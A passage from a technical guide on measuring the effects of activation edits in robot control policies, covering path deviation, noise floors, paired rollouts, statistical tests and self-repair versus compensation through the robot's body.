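With an accurate Q, this would heavily penalise the 6 mm error at the handle and ignore the choice of route around the obstacle.

Roboticists already train such estimates for other purposes. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes V-GPS, which ranks candidate actions by a learned value function, and Guided Action Flow, which steers action generation with a critic trained on successful and failed rollouts. Similar models could score an edit. But a learned estimate is least reliable for actions unlike those in its training data, and an edit may well produce such actions.

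Even an exact Q covers only one edited action, so it cannot reveal that the leaning robot falls if its 0.6 unit stays off.

### How far the path moves

Path deviation compares whole rollouts, so it includes the effects of feedback. Jin and colleagues measured it for OpenVLA on one LIBERO suite, with 250 combinations of feature and episode in each group. Zeroing event-aligned features moved the path of the robot's hand 5.37 cm further from the unedited path than zeroing random features did. Failures could account for much of this difference, since an arm that misses its object may wander anywhere, but the average deviation was still 4.47 cm for event-aligned features and 1.84 cm for random ones when both the edited and unedited rollouts succeeded. The edits therefore changed how the arm did the task even when it succeeded, an effect that success rate does not measure.

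Event-aligned edits cause more failures than random edits, so the rollouts that still succeed after them may come from easier tasks or starting positions. This can bias the comparison among successful pairs, as can the difference in size between the edits. It is therefore best to report the deviation over all pairs as well.

Path deviation also increases when an edit only delays the robot, even if the robot follows the same path with the same gait. For example, a robot walking at 1 m/s that is delayed by 0.1 seconds stays 10 cm behind its unedited counterpart for the rest of the rollout. Allowing small shifts in time, as Huang and colleagues do for actions, separates the delay from changes in the path's shape.

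### Speed and height

Physical quantities such as distance describe an intervention's effect in units that mean something outside the experiment. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons whose output vectors resemble words such as "fast" or "low", and set their activations to a constant value. They tested OpenVLA in simulation on ten tasks, with ten rollouts per task for each setting. On average, the robot's hand moved about 28% further with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. Because this compares two edits, it doesn't show whether either one changed the robot's speed relative to the unedited policy.

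A test on a real UR5 arm used π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, with ten rollouts per variant. Height was measured as the highest point the hand reached under each edited policy. The "low" edit produced the lowest paths, while the paths under the "high" edit looked much like those with no edit.

The researchers measured speed differently, by averaging the distance between successive actions that each variant predicted. All the variants received the same observations, but the robot executed only the unedited policy's actions. The "slow" edit again had an effect and the "fast" edit did not. This procedure is a one-step probe repeated along the unedited policy's path, so it measures the speed that an edited policy would command on that path, not how fast the arm would move under the edited policy's control.

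Jin and colleagues tried the same kind of edit on another arm, using π0.5 and vectors associated with "red" and "yellow". They measured how much closer the hand came to red chips than to yellow ones, over ten rollouts per condition. The results overlapped with those for random vectors. The settings differ too much for this result to refute the height result, but it shows that a vector matching a word in meaning does not guarantee the corresponding behaviour.

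Measuring only the direction of movement can hide the size of an effect. When Ahmed and colleagues clamped OpenVLA's features, two of the edits made the arm move in the intended direction on 94% and 99% of steps. After 20 steps, the first had shifted the arm by 5 cm and the second by 21 cm.

### Lift height, screening and retesting

Jin and colleagues also measured how high the robot lifts a bowl before placing it. On each of two tasks, they screened six features of the π0.5 action expert, three from their rankings and three chosen at random. They scaled each feature's activation by factors between 0 and 2. They later tested another feature, number 21, on 30 new starting states. The table gives the results at 1.5 times the normal activation.

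| Feature | How they chose it | Change in maximum lift | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 948 | Random sample, stood out in screening | +6.1 cm | 30 of 30 |
| 846 | Ranking, stood out in screening | +7.2 cm | 20 of 20 |
| 21 | Ranking, tested on unused starts | +0.945 cm | 29 of 30 |

Screening tends to inflate such numbers because chance often contributes to the largest measured effect. Suppose six features each have a true effect of 1 cm, and chance shifts each measured average with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The largest of the six measurements will average about 2.3 cm, but retesting that feature on new starts will give 1 cm on average.

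Luck alone probably does not explain a rise of 6 or 7 cm. The confidence interval for feature 21 runs from 0.43 to 1.46 cm, which implies a standard error of about 0.26 cm. With noise of that size, picking the best of six features would add only about 0.3 cm. But trying several strengths makes a lucky result more likely, and the screened features may have been noisier, so features 948 and 846 are still worth retesting on new starts.

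Retesting the top feature from a screening corrects for luck but does not show that the feature is typical. Even if feature 948 reliably adds 6 cm, most features may add nothing. The 0.945 cm result comes from a different feature and a different SAE, so it does not measure how much the screening inflated the larger numbers.

Measurements of physical quantities also need random edits as controls. With feature 21 amplified, the bowl rose 2.2 cm higher than with a random feature amplified by the same factor, but about 1.3 cm of that difference came from the random edit lowering the lift. In a similar test with a milk carton, editing another ranked feature lifted the carton higher than no edit did, but no higher than a random edit did.

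An average height can also mix how high the robot lifts with whether it lifts at all. Zeroing feature 21 reduced the maximum lift by 14.1 cm, but all 30 rollouts failed, so the reduction reflects failure at the task more than a tendency toward lower paths. Researchers should decide beforehand whether to include failed rollouts, and report how many there were.

### Gait phase and time to fall

For a walking robot, time to fall can distinguish edits that all reduce the success rate to zero. Starting from a lean of 0.01 radians, the leaning robot falls at step 49 without its 0.6 unit and at step 14 without either unit. If the robot doesn't fall during a rollout, it is better to record "no fall within the limit" than to enter the time limit as the fall time, because that would make the average depend on how long the experimenter let the robot run.

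Gait phase measures the lasting shift in timing that a brief pulse can cause in an otherwise normal walk. It needs circular averaging because the arithmetic mean of 350 and 10 degrees is 180, while the correct mean phase is 0. Phase is meaningless once the robot has stopped walking.

### Success rate and stages

The success rate measures whether the robot completes its task, and it counts every successful route around an obstacle equally. However, it doesn't show how the robot succeeded or failed, and it saturates near 0% and 100%.

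Recording the last stage each rollout reached recovers some of the lost detail. Abbas and colleagues distinguish trials in which the hand never closed on the connector, closed without a firm enough grip, pulled the connector out, or inserted it. Cowling reports that, with 200 training demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Among rollouts in which the arm started moving, the rates were 71% and 73%, so nearly all of the difference came from how often the arm started moving. A similar pattern after an edit would suggest that the edited component helps to begin the movement, not to grasp the object. The rollouts that reach a stage may differ between conditions, as in the path comparison, so the report should give the number that reached each stage out of all rollouts.

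### Fix three measures in advance

A practical set of measures has one near the edit, one for the motion and one for the task, because no single measure covers the whole chain from activation to outcome.

| Level | Robot arm placing a bowl | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Near the edit | Change in the commanded upward movement, in mm, at recorded states just before and after the grasp | Change in the knee target, in degrees, at several phases of the stride |
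| Motion | Maximum height of the bowl above the table | Forward speed, or phase shift after a pulse |
| Task | Success rate, with the last stage reached | Share of rollouts without a fall, with the time of each fall |

Researchers should choose the motion measure based on their hypothesis. If they think a feature controls lifting, the height of the bowl is a better test than the average deviation of the path. An experiment that replays one task's activations in another task needs a different task measure, such as the override rate that Grant and colleagues use.

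Before running the edited policy, the researcher should write down the units, the states or time window, the treatment of failed rollouts and the expected direction of each effect. Otherwise, they can easily find a false effect by trying enough measures. If an edit does nothing, at least one of 20 independent measures will still pass a 5% significance test 64% of the time. Measurements the researcher didn't plan can still suggest what to test next, but the researcher needs to confirm a surprising one with fresh rollouts before counting it as a result.

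## Pair the rollouts, measure the noise floor and count the trials

A robot policy can succeed in one rollout and fail in the next without any edit, so part of the difference between an edited and an unedited success rate is chance. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured how large the effect of chance can be. It ran one checkpoint of GR00T N1.5 ten times on each of five fixed simulated scenes, varying only the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. Across ten repeats of this experiment, the success rate ranged from 12% to 28%. With 100 runs per scene, it still ranged from 19.6% to 22.6%.

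### Fix the three sources of variation

Pairing removes some of this chance variation. The experimenter runs an edited and an unedited rollout from the same starting state with the same random seeds and compares the two outcomes.

The starting state includes the object positions, the joint angles and, for a walking robot, the terrain and any planned pushes. Saving the simulator's state and loading it into both runs makes all of these identical. Changing the seed does not always change the starting state. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) describes a LIBERO evaluation in which three seeds give 6,000 rollouts, but every seed uses the same official starting states. The extra seeds therefore measure variation from the simulator and the policy's sampling without testing the policy in new situations.

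Diffusion and flow policies also need the same starting noise at each call. The GR00T study fixed this noise for its main comparisons after seeing how much the success rate varied when it wasn't fixed.

The simulator is harder to control because a computer rounds after every addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and a GPU may change that order each time. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven simulators by rolling a steel ball into a stack of 27 cubes, with fixed seeds and 16 parallel copies per run. In Isaac Lab, the cubes' final positions differed by an average of 4.2 cm between parallel copies, but repeating the whole batch gave the same result to the reported precision. In MuJoCo Playground, the parallel copies were identical, but the results differed by 1.4 cm between runs. MuJoCo Warp varied in both ways, and MJX and Genesis in neither.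 These results come from one graphics card and one version of each simulator. For a simulator that behaves like Isaac Lab, they suggest running the edited and unedited policies in separate batches and comparing the same slot in each, rather than running both policies in one batch.

Camera images can differ too. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) reports that the same checkpoint and seed can diverge on different GPU models because the renderer does not produce identical pixels. On one humanoid benchmark, changing the GPU moved the success rate by several points. *How VLAs (Really) Work in Open-World Environments* (2026) reran a published checkpoint with its official seeds on local machines and found gaps of more than 27% on some tasks. It suggests the simulator as one possible cause. Both rollouts in a pair should therefore run on the same hardware and software.

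On a physical robot, the experimenter can fix the sampling noise and put the objects back in nearly the same places, but cannot repeat the physics exactly. The room, the motors and the operator also change over a day. To deal with this, a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs all the policies in random order for each starting arrangement, and the evaluators do not know which policy is running (*Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 2026).

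### Why shared seeds stop matching

Two runs with the same seed draw from the same list of random numbers, but they can assign those numbers to different events. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated vaccine that has no effect. The program draws one extra random number for each vaccinated person, so every later event receives a different number than it did in the run without the vaccine, and the two epidemics differ.

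The same can happen with a hook. If a resampling ablation picks its replacement values with the generator that also supplies the policy's noise, every later action chunk starts from different noise, even at a site that has no effect on the action. The remedy that Buffalo and colleagues propose is to compute each random number from the identity of the event. For a robot this could be

noise = g(seed, rollout number, policy call, purpose)

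so that call 40 starts from the same noise in both runs, whatever happened before it. In some disease simulations, aligning the draws cut the number of runs needed for a given precision more than tenfold, as Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, report.

Even aligned noise is of little use once the trajectories separate. At call 40 the robot in the edited run may be in a different position, and noise that would send it left around an obstacle from one position may send it right from another. From then on, matching the noise does little to keep the two runs comparable, and feedback can widen the gap between them.

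The benefit of pairing depends on how similar the two outcomes remain. If Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without the edit, the average difference over n pairs has variance

(Var Y₁ + Var Y₀ − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)) / n

Pairing makes the comparison more precise when the covariance is positive. When the covariance is zero, pairing is only as precise as using separate rollouts, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out for economic simulations. Robot experiments usually retain some positive covariance, because a starting state that is hard for the unedited policy tends to be hard for the edited one.

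### Net effect and sensitivity

Pairs also carry information that two success rates do not. Luo, Xie and colleagues use it in the Interventional Memory Evaluation Protocol, which they present in *Beyond Success Rate*. Among n pairs, let b be the number in which the edit turns a success into a failure, and c the number in which it turns a failure into a success. Then

net effect = (b − c)/n

sensitivity = (b + c)/n

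Suppose the unedited policy succeeds in 80 of 100 rollouts and the edited one in 78, with b = 12 and c = 10. The net effect is a loss of only 2 percentage points, but the sensitivity is 22% because 22 of the 100 rollouts ended differently.

That 22% may still be due to chance. If the two runs of each pair were independent, success rates of 80% and 78% would produce different outcomes in 0.80 × 0.22 + 0.20 × 0.78 = 33% of pairs. The experimenter has to measure how many outcomes change under a meaningless edit.

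### The noise floor

The noise floor is the share of paired outcomes that change under an exact repeat or a meaningless edit. Luo and colleagues measured it in several settings. Most of their edits change a policy's memory bank, which stores vectors from earlier moments for the policy to retrieve when it acts. In the Remember Color task, the robot sees a coloured cube and must later pick the cube of the same colour from several. In Shell Game, the robot must touch the cup that hides an object. In these tests, the camera was blacked out after the cue.

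| Setting | Control | Outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remember Color | Exact repeat | 0 of 388 |
| Remember Color | Change in the last digit | 46 of 388 (11.9%) |
| Shell Game, two memory designs | Exact repeat | 0 of 400 in each |
| Shell Game, two memory designs | Change in the last digit | 1.0% and 2.5% |
| π0.5 carrying out drawer instructions | Same instruction again | 54 of 202 (26.7%) |
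| π0.5 carrying out drawer instructions | One byte of the instruction changed | 51 of 202 (25.2%) |

The last-digit edit moves each stored number to the next value that the computer can represent. It adds no information about the cube's colour, yet it changed 11.9% of outcomes. Some of that change may come from the code that installs edits in the Remember Color memory, because the exact repeat bypassed that code. Writing the original values back through the same code, as in the first test of the acceptance check for hooks, would isolate the code's effect.

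Many individual outcomes can change while the success rate stays almost the same. When π0.5 was replayed on the same instructions, 30 successes became failures and 24 failures became successes, but the success rate fell only from 77.2% to 74.3%. Without that replay, the one-byte edit would seem to have changed a quarter of all outcomes. In a smaller test with eight replays per case, most of the instability came from a few fragile cases.

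The lesson applies to any activation edit. Vectors from a memory bank enter the network as activations, so changing them affects the robot through the same later layers and feedback loop as an edit made directly by a hook. If an SAE edit changes 12% of outcomes, the cause may therefore be only the policy's sensitivity to small numerical disturbances. Each experiment needs its own noise floor, measured with the same policy, task and hook, because the floor differed about tenfold between the two memory tasks. The policy was close to guessing on Remember Color, which may have made its choices unusually easy to change.

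Besides an exact repeat and a last-digit edit, the experiment needs a norm-matched control, which is an edit of the same size as the one under test but in another direction. The edit under test is usually much larger than a last-digit edit, and the control shows how many outcomes change merely because of that size. If all the edits use the same starting states, the experimenter can count the starts where only the real edit changes the outcome and the starts where only the control does. If the first count is clearly higher, that is evidence that the edit's direction matters.

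### How many rollouts to run

The usual plan allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For unpaired rollouts with success rates p₁ and p₂ and their average p̄, the number needed in each arm is about

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 90% and 80%, this is (0.99 + 0.42)²/0.01, or 199.

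| Success rates to tell apart | Rollouts per arm |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 20 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 |
| 90% and 85% | 686 |
| 70% and 60% | 356 |

*Physical AI* gives the last figure as a warning about small evaluations. Twenty rollouts are enough to notice that an edit has severely degraded a policy, though an exact test needs slightly more rollouts. Twenty are too few to measure a moderate loss of performance.

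A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. A policy with a true success rate of 83% has about a 2.5% chance (0.83²⁰) of succeeding 20 times in a row, so the exact 95% confidence interval after 20 successes in 20 trials is 83% to 100%. Jin and colleagues' perfect score with feature 846 amplified is therefore consistent with a drop of about 13 points from the unedited policy's 96%.

Robot researchers often use samples of this size. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) describe 10 to 60 trials per setting as typical in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*. Both *SHAPE* (2026) and *SuperSuit* (2026) use 20 real-robot trials per task and report wide intervals. For 17 successes in 20, the interval in *SuperSuit* is 64.0% to 94.8%. The Toyota team runs 50 rollouts per task and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends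 about 100 for a single rate, which keeps the uncertainty within ten percentage points either way. It also finds large evaluations that report no intervals, including one with thousands of rollouts.

### McNemar's test for paired outcomes

McNemar's test can show whether the edit changes the success rate, and it uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. If the edit has no net effect, a changed outcome is equally likely to go either way, so the exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of getting min(b, c) or fewer heads in b + c fair coin tosses, capped at 1. With b = 12 and c = 10, p is 0.83. With more than about 25 changed pairs, researchers often use an approximation, comparing (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution.

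Pairing can give stronger evidence of a difference than the totals alone. Suppose 90 of 100 unedited rollouts succeed and 80 of 100 edited ones. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two groups as unrelated, gives p = 0.07. If only the unedited rollout succeeds in 12 pairs (b = 12) and only the edited one in 2 (c = 2), McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.013.

The number of pairs needed depends on how strongly the outcomes within each pair are correlated. Detecting a drop in success rate from 90% to 80% with 80% power takes about 202 pairs if the outcomes are independent, 108 if 12% of pairs change for the worse and 2% for the better, and 76 if every change is for the worse. A pilot with exact repeats shows roughly where an experiment falls in this range.

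McNemar's test compares b with c, so it does not test how sensitive outcomes are to an edit. An edit with b = c = 30 gets p = 1 although it changed 60 outcomes. To test whether an edit changes more outcomes than a control edit does, the experimenter can use McNemar's test to compare the number of starts where only the edit changed the outcome with the number where only the control did.

The test also assumes that pairs are independent, but runs from the same scene tend to end alike. If the correlation within a scene is 0.2, 75 runs split evenly across five scenes carry about as much information as 75/(1 + 14 × 0.2), or about 20, independent runs.

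### Intervals that resample by task

The same problem arises with tasks. In an extreme example, the 16.7% success rate of Jin and colleagues' held edit came from ten tasks that always failed and two that always succeeded.

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data with replacement and recalculating the result. Resampling rollouts within each task gives an interval of zero width here, because every rollout in a task ended the same way. Resampling all 180 rollouts as if they were independent gives an interval of about 12% to 23%. Resampling whole tasks, with all their rollouts, gives an interval of 0% to about 42%.

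Resampling within tasks gives an interval for these 12 tasks, while resampling the tasks themselves gives one for similar, untested tasks. More rollouts on the same tasks barely narrow the second interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* similarly notes that the number of objects limits the precision of estimates for unfamiliar objects. The zero-width interval shows that bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when outcomes barely vary, so Luo and colleagues also report exact bounds when few outcomes change.

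### Correct for the number of features

An experimenter who tests 100 inert features at the 5% level should expect up to five false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each feature's p-value must be 0.0005 or lower. McNemar's test then requires at least 12 changed outcomes, even if they all go the same way, compared with six when only one feature is tested. With 50 pairs per feature, a drop of less than 24 percentage points could not pass.

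Holm's method, which Luo and colleagues use, is never stricter than Bonferroni and is often less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of making any false discovery. For a first screening, it may be enough to limit the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features (the false discovery rate) and then retest those features on new starting states.

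With the correction, telling 90% from 80% at a level of 0.0005 takes about 475 unpaired rollouts per arm instead of 199, so screening with one-step probes first saves even more rollouts.

### Claims of no effect

In the example with b = 12 and c = 10, the p-value of 0.83 does not show that the edit is harmless, because the 95% interval for the net effect runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 7.

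In an equivalence test, the experimenter must show that the effect is small. The experimenter first chooses the largest effect too small to matter, say 5 points, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and +5. (The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%.) The example's interval runs from −6 to 10, so it fails. If 22% of outcomes change and the true net effect is zero, the test needs about 750 pairs to have 80% power.

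Luo and colleagues ran a test of this size, with 690 pairs of rollouts on Remember Color tasks. In each pair, they kept the records of an earlier attempt for one rollout and cleared them for the other. The robot succeeded only with the records in 68 pairs and only without them in 66. The net effect was 0.3 points, with a 90% interval from −2.5 to 3.0, so an average effect as large as 5 points is unlikely. But the effects on individual tasks ranged from −3.5 to +5.2 points, so the edit could still do harm on some of them.

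The noise floor also affects how many pairs such tests need. For another equivalence test, the same researchers assumed that a control edit would change 5% of outcomes. It changed 12–15%, so the test was less sensitive to small effects than they had planned. Measuring the floor in a pilot before setting the number of pairs avoids this problem.

### Stop early without inflating false positives

Rollouts arrive one at a time, so experimenters can check for significance as they go. Stopping as soon as the result is significant, or adding ten more rollouts when it is nearly significant, invalidates an ordinary significance test. Checking a 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%.

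Sequential tests allow repeated checks. Several of them work by betting against the claim that the edit does no harm. The experimenter starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes half of it on each pair. A change from success to failure multiplies the money by 1.5, a change from failure to success multiplies it by 0.5, and a pair with equal outcomes leaves it unchanged. If the edit does no harm on average, the bet is not favourable, and the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The experimenter can therefore check after every pair and stop at 20 units, with a false positive rate of at most 5%.

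Eight harmful changes in a row are enough to end the experiment, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. If an edit cuts success from 96% to zero, the experiment would typically end after eight or nine pairs. For the drop from 90% to 80%, with 12% harmful and 2% helpful changes, the experiment would take roughly 90 pairs on average, and sometimes far more.

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) uses a bet of this form to compare robot policies, but adjusts the stake as results come in. Its test also accepts partial credit, such as the last stage a robot reached, and needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than tests with a fixed sample size. An earlier test by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues handles only success and failure. The experimenter sets a maximum number of trials, and the test makes no decision if the evidence is still weak when they run out. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than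 earlier sequential methods.

To estimate the size of an effect, a researcher can use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every trial. The probability that all the intervals in a 95% confidence sequence contain the true value is at least 95%, whereas an ordinary 95% interval is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies confidence sequences to activation patching and ablation. The simplest version divides the 5% error probability among all possible stopping times, which makes the intervals wider. After 100 trials, its interval extends 26 percentage points on either side of the estimate, compared with at most about 10 for an ordinary interval.

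Betting makes the intervals narrower when the scores vary little. The method places a separate bet against each possible average, and the interval contains the averages whose bets have not yet won enough to rule them out. In GPT-2 Small, a language model, Asiaee showed that patching a circuit of 13 attention heads restores at least 90% of a behaviour on average. Showing this took 102 samples with betting and 1,875 with the simple version.

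Those samples were single passes through a language model, but the method works with any score that has known limits, including a rollout's success or failure. For paired rollouts, the score is the difference between the two outcomes, which lies between −1 and 1. An experimenter who tracks several features at once must still divide the 5% among them. The starting states must also be in random order, because a sequence that begins with the easiest task may stop before it reaches the one where the edit matters.

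## Separate compensation in the network from compensation through the body

A robot may keep working after part of its policy network is ablated because something else compensates for the missing part. This can happen in three ways, and each needs its own test. Later layers of the network may respond to the edit within the same policy call. The robot may end up in a different state, which the policy then observes and corrects. If training continues with the part missing, the policy may also learn to manage without it.

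| Source of compensation | Test |
|---|---|
| Later layers, within one policy call | Make the edit at a recorded observation, once with the later components held at their unedited activations and once with them free to respond |
| The robot's changed state | Replay the unedited run's observations through the edited network, and compare the result with the actions of the edited rollout |
| Further training | Train a second policy with the part missing throughout, and compare it with the finished policy after the same ablation |

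### Split the change in action into two parts

Let π be the intact policy and π̃ the edited one. Start an intact and an edited rollout from the same state, and let o and õ be their observations at the same step. For any policy without memory, adding and subtracting π̃(o) gives

π̃(õ) − π(o) = [π̃(o) − π(o)] + [π̃(õ) − π̃(o)]

The first bracket is the direct effect of the edit at the states of the intact run. The second is the state-mediated effect, which is how the edited policy reacts to being in a different state.

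The two rollouts give π(o) and π̃(õ). To get π̃(o), the researcher replays the intact run's observations through the edited network in open loop. For a flow policy, all of these calls need the same starting noise.

The leaning robot is an example of the calculation. Its physics are x′ = 1.4x + u, its two units have gains of 0.6 and 0.3, and it starts at a lean of 0.1 radians. Both runs have the same observation at the first step, so the whole difference in action is a direct effect of the edit. By the second step, the intact robot leans by 0.05 radians and the edited one leans by more.

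| At the second step | Zero the 0.3 unit | Zero the 0.6 unit |
|---|---|---|
| Lean in the edited run | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Intact policy at the intact lean, π(o) | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| Edited policy at the intact lean, π̃(o) | −0.030 | −0.015 |
| Edited policy at the edited lean, π̃(õ) | −0.048 | −0.033 |
| Direct effect | +0.015 | +0.030 |
| State-mediated effect | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| Total difference in action | −0.003 | +0.012 |

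Removing the 0.3 unit cuts the robot's gain by a third, yet its second action is slightly stronger than the intact robot's. The extra lean causes a correction that more than offsets the direct effect of the removal. Without the 0.6 unit, the correction offsets only 60% of the direct effect.

Similar actions do not mean the robot has recovered. After the second action, the robot without its 0.3 unit still leans by 0.064 radians, compared with 0.025 for the intact robot.

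The split is most useful in the first few calls after an edit. Later, the robot may be lifting a cup in one arm of the experiment while still reaching for it in the other. The equation still holds, but the second bracket compares two unrelated moments.

### The order of subtraction and the effect of memory

The researcher could just as well add and subtract π(õ), the action of the intact network on the edited run's observations:

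π̃(õ) − π(o) = [π̃(õ) − π(õ)] + [π(õ) − π(o)]

Measuring the edit in the states the robot reaches without the 0.3 unit, rather than in those the intact robot reaches, changes the direct effect from +0.015 to +0.024 and the state-mediated effect from −0.018 to −0.027. The difference of 0.009 is the removed gain, 0.3, times the extra lean, 0.03. It comes from the edit and the changed state together, so neither split is more correct. The difference disappears if the edit adds the same offset to the action in every state. It's best to replay both recordings through both networks and report both splits.

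If the policy has memory, its action also depends on earlier observations. The split still works if o and õ stand for whole observation histories. The researcher then replays the intact recording from its first step so that the edited network builds up its own memory.

Replaying single observations can miss the compensation altogether. The leaning robot with integral action keeps a running total of past errors. If we add a constant push d to its action, it still ends the rollout upright and outputting zero, like the unedited robot. When we run the edited network on the intact recording, where the lean is always zero, its running total stays at zero and it outputs d. So the direct effect is d and the state-mediated effect is −d. Both runs end with the same observation, and all of the compensation comes from the running total that built up during the earlier leaning.

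A stored value can change because the edit alters how the network writes it, because the robot passed through different states, or both. *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?* (Li, Huang and Duan, 2026) separates these routes for training gradients. If a policy stores n = w·s, where s is a past physical state and w is a weight, the product rule gives the derivative of n one term for the change in w and one for the change in s. In a full policy, some gradient paths use both routes, and blocking either route removes them. Similarly, the part of an activation edit's effect that depends on both routes can't be attributed to either one alone.

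Their experiments also suggest when this extra work on memory is worthwhile. In a simulated quadrotor, blocking one or both routes raised the final tracking error by 13% to 34% when the velocity reading was very noisy or missing, and by at most 0.3% when it was exact. These figures concern learning rather than ablation, but a policy that must infer something from its history is more likely to compensate through memory.

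Some inputs are hard to classify. The fly-inspired humanoid's previous outputs, for example, arrive with the observation but work like memory. To count them as memory, the researcher should feed the edited network its own previous outputs during the replay instead of the recorded ones.

### Self-repair within a single pass

Language-model researchers use the term "self-repair" for compensation by later components. GPT-2 Small, for example, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When researchers ablated the attention heads that copy the name, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over some of the copying. *The Hydra Effect* reported similar responses to ablating whole attention layers.

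In such experiments, researchers deleted a component and then looked for others whose contribution changed. But a deletion gives only one measurement, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on when a signal disappears from one that always responds in proportion to that signal.

Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the edit on their λ scale, where 1 means no change and −1 a full swap. At each strength, they measured how much a later unit contributed to the model's true-or-false verdict. They found that

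contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the edited neuron, and γ is a fixed gain. If γ is negative, they call the unit a counterweight. It opposes the upstream neuron in the intact model, and its opposition shrinks as the upstream signal weakens. After a deletion this looks like repair, although the unit is following the same rule as before.

A leaning robot's policy can also contain a unit that partly cancels another. Suppose one unit outputs −0.9x, and a later unit multiplies that output by −1/3 and adds the result, +0.3x, so the action is −0.6x. Zeroing the first unit while holding the later one at its unedited value changes the action by 0.9x. If the later unit is recomputed after the edit, its output also drops to zero and the action changes by only 0.6x. The later unit seems to have compensated for a third of the damage, but it multiplied its input by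 −1/3 both before and after the edit.

The evidence for the linear rule is fairly strong within its range. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½, where it explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Of 81 later units in four language models, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The size of the gain correlated at 0.73 with how well the unit's input weights lined up with the upstream neuron's output, an alignment they computed without running the model. On the "Mary" task, seven of the ten heads the edit could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

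However, they chose the 81 units for the true-or-false words these units promote or suppress, so the share of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere. They also worked only with language models. A strength sweep at fixed observations would test the rule in a robot policy, since the body cannot respond during a single call.

An experiment can also appear to show self-repair when no component responds to any other. Suppose a network answers "yes" if two units add up to more than 1, and each unit outputs 1.5 on input A and 0.1 on input B. Zeroing one unit on A leaves a total of 1.5, so the answer is still "yes" and the unit seems unnecessary. But patching that unit's value from A into B raises the total from 0.2 to 1.6, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes" and makes the unit seem decisive. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026)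 proves the general result for a simplified additive model, in which patching measures the difference between a component's values on two inputs, ablation measures its absolute level on one, and neither limits the size of the other. A disagreement between patching and ablation therefore does not by itself establish self-repair.

### A rhythm circuit with and without a body

A direct way to look for compensation through the body is to ablate the same circuit with a body and without one. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* comes close to this test. Its rhythm circuit is based on spinal-cord models that earlier researchers had studied without a body. The circuit drives a simulated rat with 38 actuated joint movements, through trained modules that process sensory signals and produce motor commands. The sensory signals can reset the rhythm, so the body had a possible way to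 counteract an ablation.

The circuit's V0 neurons make the left and right legs alternate, and its V3 neurons make them move together. In living mice, removing the V0 neurons leaves bounding as the only coordinated gait. Silencing the simulated rat's V0 neurons at 0.4 m/s likewise turned its trot into a bound, so feedback from the body did not cancel the known effect of losing V0. Silencing its V3 neurons at the same speed left the trot intact.

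The rhythm circuit's weights stayed fixed during training, and the other modules were never trained with an ablation in place, so retraining cannot explain any of these results. The gaits also did not depend on finely tuned weights, since trotting remained the dominant gait even when the circuit's connections were scaled by random noise with a standard deviation of 50%.

The experiment compares types of gait rather than effect sizes, so the body may have weakened or strengthened the ablation's effect without changing the type of gait. Replaying the intact rat's sensory signals into the ablated circuit would show how much of the change comes from the circuit alone. The V3 result also applies only to one speed. V3 activity rises as the rat speeds up and helps synchronise the legs in a bound, so silencing V3 during a bound would be a more demanding test.

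### Retraining without a part

Training can completely hide the loss of a unit. If the leaning robot trained without its 0.3 unit, it could raise the remaining gain from 0.6 to 0.9 and recover exactly as before.

*Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* measures what a quadruped can do after such an adaptation. The policy adjusts five groups of commands for a conventional controller, which can produce a trot without the policy. The researchers retrained the policy five times, each time holding one group neutral in both training and testing. In the tests, they abruptly changed the robot's body velocity in six directions, by ten amounts up to 5 m/s, and counted how often the robot stayed up.

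| Commands held neutral | Survival | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.43% | |
| Foot placement | 66.60% | −10.83 |
| Body velocity | 75.06% | −2.37 |
| Ground forces | 75.93% | −1.50 |
| Gait timing | 76.31% | −1.12 |
| Body height | 76.86% | −0.57 |

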